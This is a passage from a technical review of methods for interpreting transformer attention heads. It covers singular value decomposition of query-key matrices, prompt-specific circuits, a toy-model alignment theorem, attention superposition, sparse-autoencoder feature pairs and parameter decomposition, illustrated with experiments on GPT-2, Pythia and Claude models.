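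This is still linear, so it splits into the same 64 components, and anything a component adds equally to every source token cancels.

If a token receives more than the uniform share of attention, 1/m, its relative attention is positive. Its exponentiated score exceeds the average exponentiated score, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so its score must be above average. But a token with positive relative attention can still receive less than 1/m. With scores of 3, 10, -10 and -10, the first token's relative attention is about 6.3, but it gets only 0.1% of the attention.

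In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing to it, without which the head wouldn't have attended to the token. They choose the fewest singular components whose terms add up to the relative attention, and then the fewest earlier heads and layers that account for those terms. The remaining terms add up to zero or less, so deleting the chosen directions from the attending token, with normalisation frozen, must bring its attention to the source token down to 1/m or below. For this reason, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* describes the causal link to attention as provable. Experiments are still needed to find out how the edit affects the model's answer.

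The resulting circuits matched published ones about as well as circuits found by patching methods did. The traces also revealed "control signals", which make heads attend to the first token of the text when their usual function isn't needed. Some of these signals have nearly the same direction in several heads.

### One circuit per prompt

Relative attention is only a stand-in for the attention weight, and it tends to select more components than necessary. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the real attention weight instead. Their method, ACC++, is the one that moves rotary rotations into the token vectors so that each head needs only one SVD. For a given head and pair of tokens, it works as follows:

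1. Split the token's vector into what each earlier component wrote, and project each part onto each singular vector. Every combination of a component and a singular vector is a candidate signal.
2. Calculate c_j, the amount that the candidate adds to the score of each source token j.
3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention to the chosen token s, allowing for competition from other tokens.
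4. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking until the attention falls below a threshold, which is 2.5 times the uniform share for the IOI task.

The ranking in step 3 uses integrated gradients, which scale all the scores up from zero and add up the candidate's influence along the way:

importance = (1/√d_head) ∫ p_s(t) (c_s - Σ_j p_j(t) c_j) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here p_j(t) is the attention to token j when every score is multiplied by t. A candidate that raises all the scores equally has zero importance.

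Signals that used a single singular vector were the most common kind in every model and task tested. The circuits were smaller than those from relative attention and agreed with the published circuits about as well.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. The prompts used two name orders and 15 sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by whether the recipient or the giver came first. Pythia-160M is similar in size, but its circuits grouped mainly by sentence wording.

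Name mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but responds to different signals in each. When the recipient is named second, four earlier heads mark that name with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last word. When the recipient is named first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that one inhibition component encodes a name's position. It also suggests that averaging over both orders to get a single circuit would hide part of the mechanism.

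A language model wrote these labels, and a substantial fraction of the signals counted as interpretable under a statistical test of whether the label separates 20 strongly activating examples from 20 random ones. That fraction is probably too high, because the 20 strongly activating examples are among the 40 that the language model was given when it wrote the label.

### A toy model with visible features

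We can't check directly whether singular vectors match features in a real model, because nobody knows what its features are. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore trained a toy model in which both are visible. Each input is a list f of feature strengths. A feature is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The columns w_i of a learned matrix W are the feature directions, so the token vector is Wf. Training combines two tasks:

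- **Reconstruction.** The model recovers the strengths as ReLU(W^T W f + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The loss is the squared error.
- **Attention.** One head scores a query token against several source tokens. Its attention weights should match the softmax of the target scores Σ_ij T_ij f_i g_j, where f and g are the strengths in the query and the source. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights.

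The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus λ times the attention loss. The entry T_ij sets how much the head should favour a source containing feature j when the query contains feature i. Training can adjust the feature directions and the head's weights at the same time.

| Features | Dimensions | Pairs the head should detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | none | ten pairs of opposite features, one pair per dimension |
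| 20 | 10 | 1 | one large singular value, whose two vectors match the two features |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | all four pairs match, and the most important pair aligns first |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | all 20 pairs match, with singular values in the order of the targets |

The 100-feature run used targets of 26, 25, 24 and so on down to 7. In further runs with four pairs, alignment held across a hundredfold range of λ, 10 to 30 features in 10 dimensions, head dimensions from 4 to 10, and five random seeds. It broke down when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

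### What the alignment theorem proves

Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in the query, and the columns of Y those that can occur in a source token. Suppose a head should respond only to x_1 in the query together with y_1 in the source. Ideally, x_1 and y_1 would score 1 with each other and every other pair of features would score 0. With more features than dimensions, this is usually impossible. The closest matrix in the least-squares sense is

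W* = (Σ_X^-1 x_1)(Σ_Y^-1 y_1)^T, where Σ_X = X X^T and Σ_Y = Y Y^T

Theorem 1 shows that a head trained to reproduce the attention weights of W*, or of any positive multiple of it, ends up with exactly that matrix. The proof takes three steps:

1. The cross-entropy is at its minimum only if the head's attention weights equal the target weights on essentially every input.
2. Equal softmax outputs mean that the two sets of scores differ by at most a constant for each query. The constant cancels when we compare two source tokens s_1 and s_j, so r^T (W_QK - W*)(s_j - s_1) = 0 for every query r.
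3. Multiplying by r on the left and (s_j - s_1)^T on the right and averaging over inputs puts W_QK - W* between two invertible matrices. The product is zero, so W_QK = W*.

The trained matrix therefore has rank one, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X^-1 x_1 and Σ_Y^-1 y_1. Multiplying by Σ_X^-1 is a form of whitening, which shrinks the directions that many features share. For example, if x_1 is (1, 0) and the only other query feature is (0.6, 0.8), then Σ_X^-1 x_1 is (1, -0.75), which is perpendicular to the other feature. The head can detect x_1 without interference, but the head's singular vector is 37 degrees away from x_1.

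So singular vectors are better described as detectors of features than as the features themselves. The two coincide when the features are isotropic, meaning they spread evenly in all directions, because Σ_X is then a multiple of the identity and whitening leaves directions unchanged. The ten opposite pairs in the table are isotropic.

The theorem is narrower than its informal statement, in which the head learns to respond exactly when both features are present. The formal version covers only one pair of features and trains the head on a target that is already rank one and whitened. It proves that training has a unique optimum, but not that rank one emerges from a more general task.

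### How uneven real features are

A second theorem allows for small departures from isotropy. Σ_X is now a multiple of I + E_X, where E_X is zero for evenly spread features, and e is the largest singular value of E_X. If the source features are equally uneven, the sine of the angle between feature and singular vector is less than τ/(1 - τ), with τ = 4e² + 4e. This bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when e is under about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated e for GPT-2 small, using directions learned by sparse autoencoders in place of its unknown features, and got values from 10 to 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that model.

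In a more encouraging experiment, they froze the toy model's features, stretched them along one random direction until e reached similar values, and trained only the head. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is a mild test in one respect, because the features that mattered were orthogonal before the stretching, and real features may be uneven in many directions at once.

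Multiplying each singular vector by Σ_X to undo the whitening improved the match considerably. This might help in real models too. In the theorem's setting, the covariance of the token vectors is proportional to Σ_X, so we could estimate the correction from activations without knowing the features. Real features occur at different rates and often together, so the correction would be approximate.

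### Why the features become orthogonal

Singular vectors are orthogonal to each other, so several features can match them only if those features are nearly orthogonal too. Training the toy model to detect one pair makes w_0 and w_1 orthogonal to every other feature, and the remaining 18 features share the other eight dimensions.

Franco and colleagues attribute the alignment to the reconstruction loss, which penalises overlap between features. In their third theorem, they fix the head, add a penalty on the squared dot product of two source features, and prove that the features become orthogonal if this doesn't increase the attention loss. Adding that penalty comes close to assuming the conclusion. Reconstruction also can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss produced pairs of opposite features when there was no head. The attention loss gives a reason for these pairs to break up,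 because if w_0 had an opposite partner, the partner would cancel w_0 along the direction the head reads whenever both were present.

During training, the head tends to move before the features do. In the run with four pairs, the first singular vector reached its feature around step 1,500. The second singular vector kept moving until about step 4,000, and only after that its feature turned abruptly to become orthogonal to the first feature.

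A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others uses up a whole dimension. In the 100-feature run, 40 features have such directions, which leaves 10 of the 50 dimensions for the other 60. GPT-2 small doesn't have enough dimensions to do this for all its heads. If each of its 144 heads had just three feature pairs of its own, they would need 864 orthogonal directions, but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. Heads would have to share features, or some of the features' directions would have to overlap, and we can't tell which happens from a toy model with one head.

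The runs with several pairs also gave each pair a different target. The SVD can mix two components that have nearly equal strengths, and these runs don't test how often that mixing would spoil the match.

### Rotary positions and crowded heads

Franco and colleagues also built a rotary version of the toy model, with 16-token texts and five rotary planes. The targets for three feature pairs didn't depend on distance, while the target for a fourth varied with distance at the frequency of the second-fastest plane. The singular vectors of the distance-zero matrix matched all four pairs. The model encoded the fourth pair in the plane with the matching frequency and the others in the three slowest planes. This supports the idea that slow planes carry content, though only for texts much shorter than the slow planes' periods.

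They then gave a five-dimensional head between five and ten pairs to detect. The pairs with the highest targets still got a component each. The pairs with the lowest targets all shared the component with the smallest singular value, so the head could match a query feature from one pair with a source feature from another. If real heads behave this way, their strong components may each represent a single pair while their weakest ones mix features from several.

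### Tests in Pythia and GPT-2

If singular vectors match features and a pair of tokens contains only a few relevant features, relative attention should split into a few large terms. The trained toy model behaved this way. Inputs with one relevant pair gave one large term, and inputs with none gave no sparse pattern.

For a real model, Franco and colleagues used saved training checkpoints of Pythia-160M. They ran a single IOI prompt, about Simon giving Andrew a basketball, and examined 12 heads from the known circuit. Their measure of sparsity was

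S = (average |term|)² / average (term²)

which is 1 if all terms have the same size and 1/64 if only one of 64 is non-zero. S fell during training, much as it had in the toy model. By the end, the heads typically needed only 1 to 4 components to rebuild their relative attention. In GPT-2 small, across 128 IOI prompts, the number was also small for most heads, with differences that reflect their roles.

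Rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values made the fall in S disappear. So the fall isn't just the result of a steep spectrum, which could in principle produce the same pattern because one dominant singular value would make one term dominate.

The largest contributions in Pythia also often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. This is possible because a component's contribution also depends on the tokens. Theorem 1 suggests why it happens. Whitening divides by the variation along a direction, so a feature that lies where token vectors vary a lot needs only a small weight to have the same effect on the score.

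### Other explanations for sparse sums

If singular vectors align with features, the sums should be sparse, but sparsity can also have another cause. Many token vectors in language models have large components along the same few directions. A singular vector along one of these directions can produce a large term for almost any text without representing a specific feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Relative attention helps somewhat by cancelling whatever all the source tokens have in common, but it doesn't remove a direction that all the attending tokens share.

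The rotation test can't distinguish between the two explanations either, because rotating the singular vectors moves them away from shared directions as well as from features. The rotation also changes W_QK, so the rotated head may no longer attend to the same token. The published comparison uses S rather than the number of components, so we don't know how many components a rotated head would need.

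A stricter test would leave the matrix alone. If U and V hold the singular vectors as columns and Σ is the diagonal matrix of singular values, then for any 64 by 64 rotation R,

W_QK = U Σ V^T = (U R)(R^T Σ V^T)

The right-hand side is also an exact sum of 64 rank-one terms, and it gives each pair of tokens the same score as the left-hand side. If the SVD consistently gave sparser sums than these alternatives, that would show the singular vectors themselves are special, not just the subspace they span.

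## What can singular vectors miss, and what are the alternatives?

The SVD forces its directions to be orthogonal, even though a model's features may not be. It also returns at most d_head components, ranks them by their size in the weights rather than their effect on behaviour, and covers one head at a time. Newer methods relax some of these restrictions, but they need data, training or both.

### Two features that overlap

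Suppose a head attends from French text to French names and from Italian text to Italian names. Let the unit vectors a_1 and a_2 stand for the two kinds of text, and b_1 and b_2 for the two kinds of name. The languages have a lot in common, so let a_1 and a_2 have a cosine of 0.6, and b_1 and b_2 as well. If each pair has strength 10,

W_QK = 10 a_1 b_1^T + 10 a_2 b_2^T

The two pairs interfere. French text scores 13.6 with a French name, but it also scores 12 with an Italian one. A trained head might avoid this with a different matrix, which gives matching pairs a score of 10 and mismatched pairs a score of 0. Both matrices have the same singular vectors:

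| Directions the component reads | Singular value, with interference | Singular value, without interference |
|---|---|---|
| a_1 + a_2 and b_1 + b_2 | 16 | 6.25 |
| a_1 - a_2 and b_1 - b_2 | 4 | 25 |

One component responds to both languages and the other to the difference between them, so neither corresponds to French or Italian alone. In the matrix with interference, deleting the larger component removes 94% of the score of each matching pair, so an experimenter would probably conclude that the head has a single behaviour. The components mix the two languages even though the singular values are far apart and the SVD is unique.

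A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) gives the general rule. A weight matrix that connects overlapping features is a sum of one term per feature pair, and the interference between two terms is the product of two dot products, one for each side. In this example, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which adds 3.6 to the score of each matching pair. So interference between weights can sometimes help, although interference between features seems always to be harmful. With 1,000 features on each side, there could be a million terms, too many for the 64 components of a GPT-2 small head to separate.

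### One head, several behaviours

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does at least three unrelated things. It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, which helps the model keep track of line width. It attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends from the second part of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the tokeniser splits in two.

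They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs on strongly attended pairs of tokens, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on each set. PCA is an SVD of activations after subtracting their mean. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets, but the analysis didn't fully describe even the simplest behaviour. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the head's features had revealed.

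Another head in the same model picks the right option in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text it seems to do something more general, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. PCA gave one continuous cloud. The features involved are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. If this is a single behaviour, as Luger and colleagues tentatively think, an SVD would split it into pieces, and someone reading them one at a time might never see what they have in common. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours need a rank close to d_head.

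### One behaviour, several heads

A behaviour may also be spread over several heads, so that none of them can be understood alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. The SVD of a single head would show only that head's part of the behaviour.

The first evidence came from small one-layer transformers that Anthropic trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. In these skip-trigrams, several current tokens attend to the same earlier token but need different next tokens. One head can't promote the right next token for each without also promoting wrong ones, for the same reason that a head promoting "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay". When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

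In a simpler version with two heads, one head responds to the present token alone and promotes the answer that would be right if the usual earlier token were in the text. The other head cancels this when that token is missing. So a behaviour can look spread across heads just because the researcher divided up the task differently from the model. *Gated Attention Blocks* reports a way to undo the spreading in toy models of this kind. The method trains a modified attention block to imitate the original, with a sparsity penalty on gates in the query-key part, and each skip-trigram then ends up in a single head.

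Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a second toy model, in which two heads must imitate five "true" heads. The model learns a single mixing matrix that combines both the five attention patterns and the five output-value matrices. The five heads formed a regular geometric arrangement, much like features in superposition, but this tended to happen only when the output-value matrices were sparse. The result shows at most that superposition would be useful, because the model is given attention patterns that it can add or subtract freely, whereas a real head has to produce its own pattern through softmax.

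The main evidence from a language model comes from a 2025 progress report, *Progress on Attention*, in which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained "multitoken transcoders" to imitate one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each transcoder had 100,000 learned features. Each feature reads one direction at the source token, moves that information through its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and writes one direction at the attending token. For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked apparently unrelated tokens.

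Some advantage was inevitable, since a feature that may use any mixture of heads can do everything a feature confined to one head can. The loss of readability is stronger evidence. Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the values of layers 4 and 10, separately and together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined, which they take as evidence that representations in attention extend across layers. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so their values would share much information even if their heads were unrelated.

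A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head separately but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. They also point out that a head can have several behaviours without superposition, because it can write each one along a different direction. A neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

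### Simplified heads on unfamiliar data

People often analyze only the strongest few directions of a head. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a head reduced to those directions still behaves like the original when the data change.

They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The second layer's head finds the most recent unmatched bracket. To simplify the model, they ran 1,000 training strings through it, took the SVD of that head's queries and keys together, and projected both onto the first few singular vectors. With only 4 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but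 the simplified model often disagreed with it. With 8 dimensions, the simplified model failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and these are often enough for familiar strings. A simplified model can also misrepresent the original by outperforming it. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention with full attention to the highest-scoring token, the model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested strings.

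They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. When they cut one head that looks like an induction head from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept only 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, and as few as 61% in an unseen language. This makes sense if copying arbitrary words takes many directions, as the previous-token link in GPT-2 small seems to.

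The experiment used small models and simplified one head at a time. It also decomposed activations rather than W_QK, and its choice of strongest directions depends on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates. An SVD of W_QK avoids both problems, but keeping only its largest components may still drop something that matters on unfamiliar text.

### Weighting by covariance

Data can also improve the SVD without any training. Let C_q be the covariance of the vectors at attending tokens and C_k the covariance at source tokens. We take the SVD of

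C_q^(1/2) W_QK C_k^(1/2)

and then multiply its singular vectors by C_q^(1/2) on the query side and C_k^(1/2) on the key side. This helps because it rescales the space so that uncorrelated features become orthogonal.

In the language example, if French pairs score 12, Italian pairs 8 and mismatched pairs 0, the first singular vector of W_QK has cosines of 0.56 with a_1 and -0.33 with a_2, so it matches neither. If the features are uncorrelated and equally common, the weighted version recovers a_1, a_2, b_1 and b_2 exactly. Real features don't meet these conditions. A text in French usually isn't in Italian, so the French and Italian features are correlated, and when there are more features than dimensions, the features can't all become orthogonal.

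*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses covariance to isolate one chosen property at a time:

1. Collect queries and keys from pairs of tokens that match in the property, and average q k^T over them.
2. Do the same for pairs that don't match, holding other properties constant.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. Contributions from the other properties cancel.
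4. Take the SVD of the difference. If the property takes up r dimensions, the first r singular vectors give a subspace for it in the queries and another in the keys.

The derivation assumes that the keys carry almost none of the information the head moves after attending. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* applies the method to large language models and finds readable subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, the way a model tracks which items belong together. Unlike separate SVD components, these subspaces can overlap. However, the researcher has to know which property to look for and be able to vary it, so the method can't list what a head does. Changing coordinates inside the head would also alter the individual singular vectors, so the subspace is more meaningful than any one direction in it.

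### Pairs of learned features

A more ambitious approach learns the features first. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream writes each vector as

x = Σ_m f_m d_m + c + e

where d_m is a feature's direction, f_m is how active it is, c is a constant and e is the error. Substituting this on both sides of the attention score gives

score(i, j) = Σ_mn f_m(i) f_n(j) d_m^T W_QK d_n + terms that contain c or e

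The features don't have to be orthogonal, and there can be far more than d_head of them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) treats each term of such a sum as a rule, in which feature a at one position and feature b at another make an output feature more or less likely.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry the name attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying and guessed generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of the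 other heads cut that number by more than half, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

A version with "Aunt Mary Sue" is closer to the language example. When the model continues "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" matches one for "the token after Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matches itself. The cross terms are small, so the part of the matrix that handles these features has rank at least 2. An SVD of W_QK might not put the two matches in different components.

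Kamath and colleagues also found heads that check whether a statement is right. When the model is asked whether a banana is a certain colour, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits and others if it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive in the heads that respond to a fit and negative in those that respond to a mismatch, so in this case a calculation on the weights alone supports the interpretation based on features.

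Features can also explain attention that the tokens alone don't. Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features about Zambia at the "a", and the later head attends between mismatched places. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

The method takes a lot of computation because it requires training a sparse autoencoder for every layer. If 100 features are active at each token, a single score has 10,000 terms. The expansion explains a score but not how scores compete in softmax, so researchers have to inspect inhibiting effects by hand. It is exact only if we count the error terms, which can hide important steps. Kamath and colleagues couldn't work out how the model computes its "correct answer" feature because errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

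Sparse autoencoders may also learn the wrong features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested them on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where they could build reference features from the known names and positions. The autoencoders found readable features, but editing those features controlled the model less well than editing the reference features. Autoencoders trained on the task tended to miss one of two relevant properties if the other was even slightly stronger. They also split properties with only two values into many smaller features with no clear meaning.

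Jermyn and colleagues tried learning query and key features directly, with each query feature interacting only with its matching key feature. This has the same form as an SVD, but there can be more than d_head features and they need not be orthogonal. Even so, the team struggled to reproduce a head's attention accurately with far fewer than d_head active pairs. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and adding more didn't help. The team suspects that pairs of single directions are too simple and has moved on to features with more dimensions. If they are right, removing the SVD's orthogonality constraint would not be enough to fix it.

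### Learning the pieces by removing them

Goodfire, an interpretability company, decomposes the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, calls its method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It works as follows:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, which may overlap and may outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. A small remainder makes the sum exact.
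2. Train a second network to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask between g and 1, and require the model's output probabilities to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with importance 0 may therefore be present, absent or anywhere in between.
4. Choose some masks at random, and search for others that do as much damage as possible.

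Further penalties limit the number of important subcomponents and how often each one is important. The third step keeps the method from learning a separate subcomponent for every training example, which it could do if it only had to work with all the unimportant subcomponents removed. When VPD was given eight times as many subcomponents, it used about the same number, so it doesn't seem to split features as autoencoders do.

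In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer, the decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and a typical token needed 205 of them.

For attention, VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all six heads at once. If query subcomponent c reads v_c and writes u_c, and key subcomponent k reads y_k and writes z_k, then

W_QK = Σ_ck (u_c · z_k) v_c y_k^T

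Each head uses its own slice of u_c and z_k, but v_c and y_k are the same for every head. The model uses rotary encoding, so a rotation goes between u_c and z_k. In the second layer, VPD used 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs that cover all six heads at every distance. A separate SVD for each head would give a total of 768 components for each distance.

Three of the behaviours that the researchers traced in this layer are:

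| Query subcomponent active on | Key subcomponent active on | Effect | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost every token | almost every token | attention to the previous token and others nearby | most, strongest in head 1 |
| almost every token | punctuation, brackets, newlines | attention to earlier boundaries in the text | most, at different distances |
| "is", "was", "seems" and similar verbs | "it" or "there" | detects phrases such as "there is" | mainly 3, some in 5 |

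Removing the interaction behind the first behaviour destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or strong amount of it, which is good evidence of a shared mechanism. But the penalties also encourage merging similar computations from different heads into one piece, so the method favours this kind of result. The result also doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard for attention superposition, because head 1 is recognisable as a previous-token head by itself. The detector for "there is" is rather crude, and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

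Results from VPD also cast doubt on very small circuits. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this prediction when all others are absent. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for ways to lower the probability by switching some of the other subcomponents partly back on, it fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand this search had 150 subcomponents, and the worst masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test their learned masks for singular components this way, so their circuits may leave out components that matter.

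In practice, the decomposition is far from exact. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder raises the model's prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.72, but keeping only those with importance above 0.5 raises it to 3.02, a level the model had reached after 8% of its training. The KL divergence from the original predictions grows from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks to 40 after 320. The researchers don't know how much robustness to demand, because a strong enough search might also exploit harmless noise in unused weights.

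### The case for keeping the SVD

| Method | What it needs | Directions available | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of W_QK or W_OV | weights | up to d_head, orthogonal | nothing, if we keep every component |
| Covariance-weighted SVD | weights and a sample of activations | up to d_head, may overlap | nothing, if the sample covers every direction the head reads |
| Contrastive covariance | prompts that vary a chosen property | a few per property | all other properties |
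| Feature pairs | a trained autoencoder for each layer | as many as the learned features | autoencoder errors |
| VPD | training over the whole model | can exceed the dimensions, shared by heads | a small remainder, and more if we drop unimportant pieces |

The SVD requires no training, and its components add up exactly to the head's matrix. Computing it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Repeated runs on the same weights give the same components, except that signs can flip and vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix. Autoencoders and VPD depend on the training text and on many settings, so a researcher who finds a strange feature has to check whether it comes from the model or the method.

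The SVD also gives the exact subspace a head reads from, even when the individual singular vectors mean little. A feature found by any method can affect the head's queries only through its component in the span of the u_k of W_QK. Projecting the feature onto those 64 directions takes one small matrix multiplication. If the projection is almost zero, the feature can barely affect the head's queries, and a readable label for it does little to explain that head.
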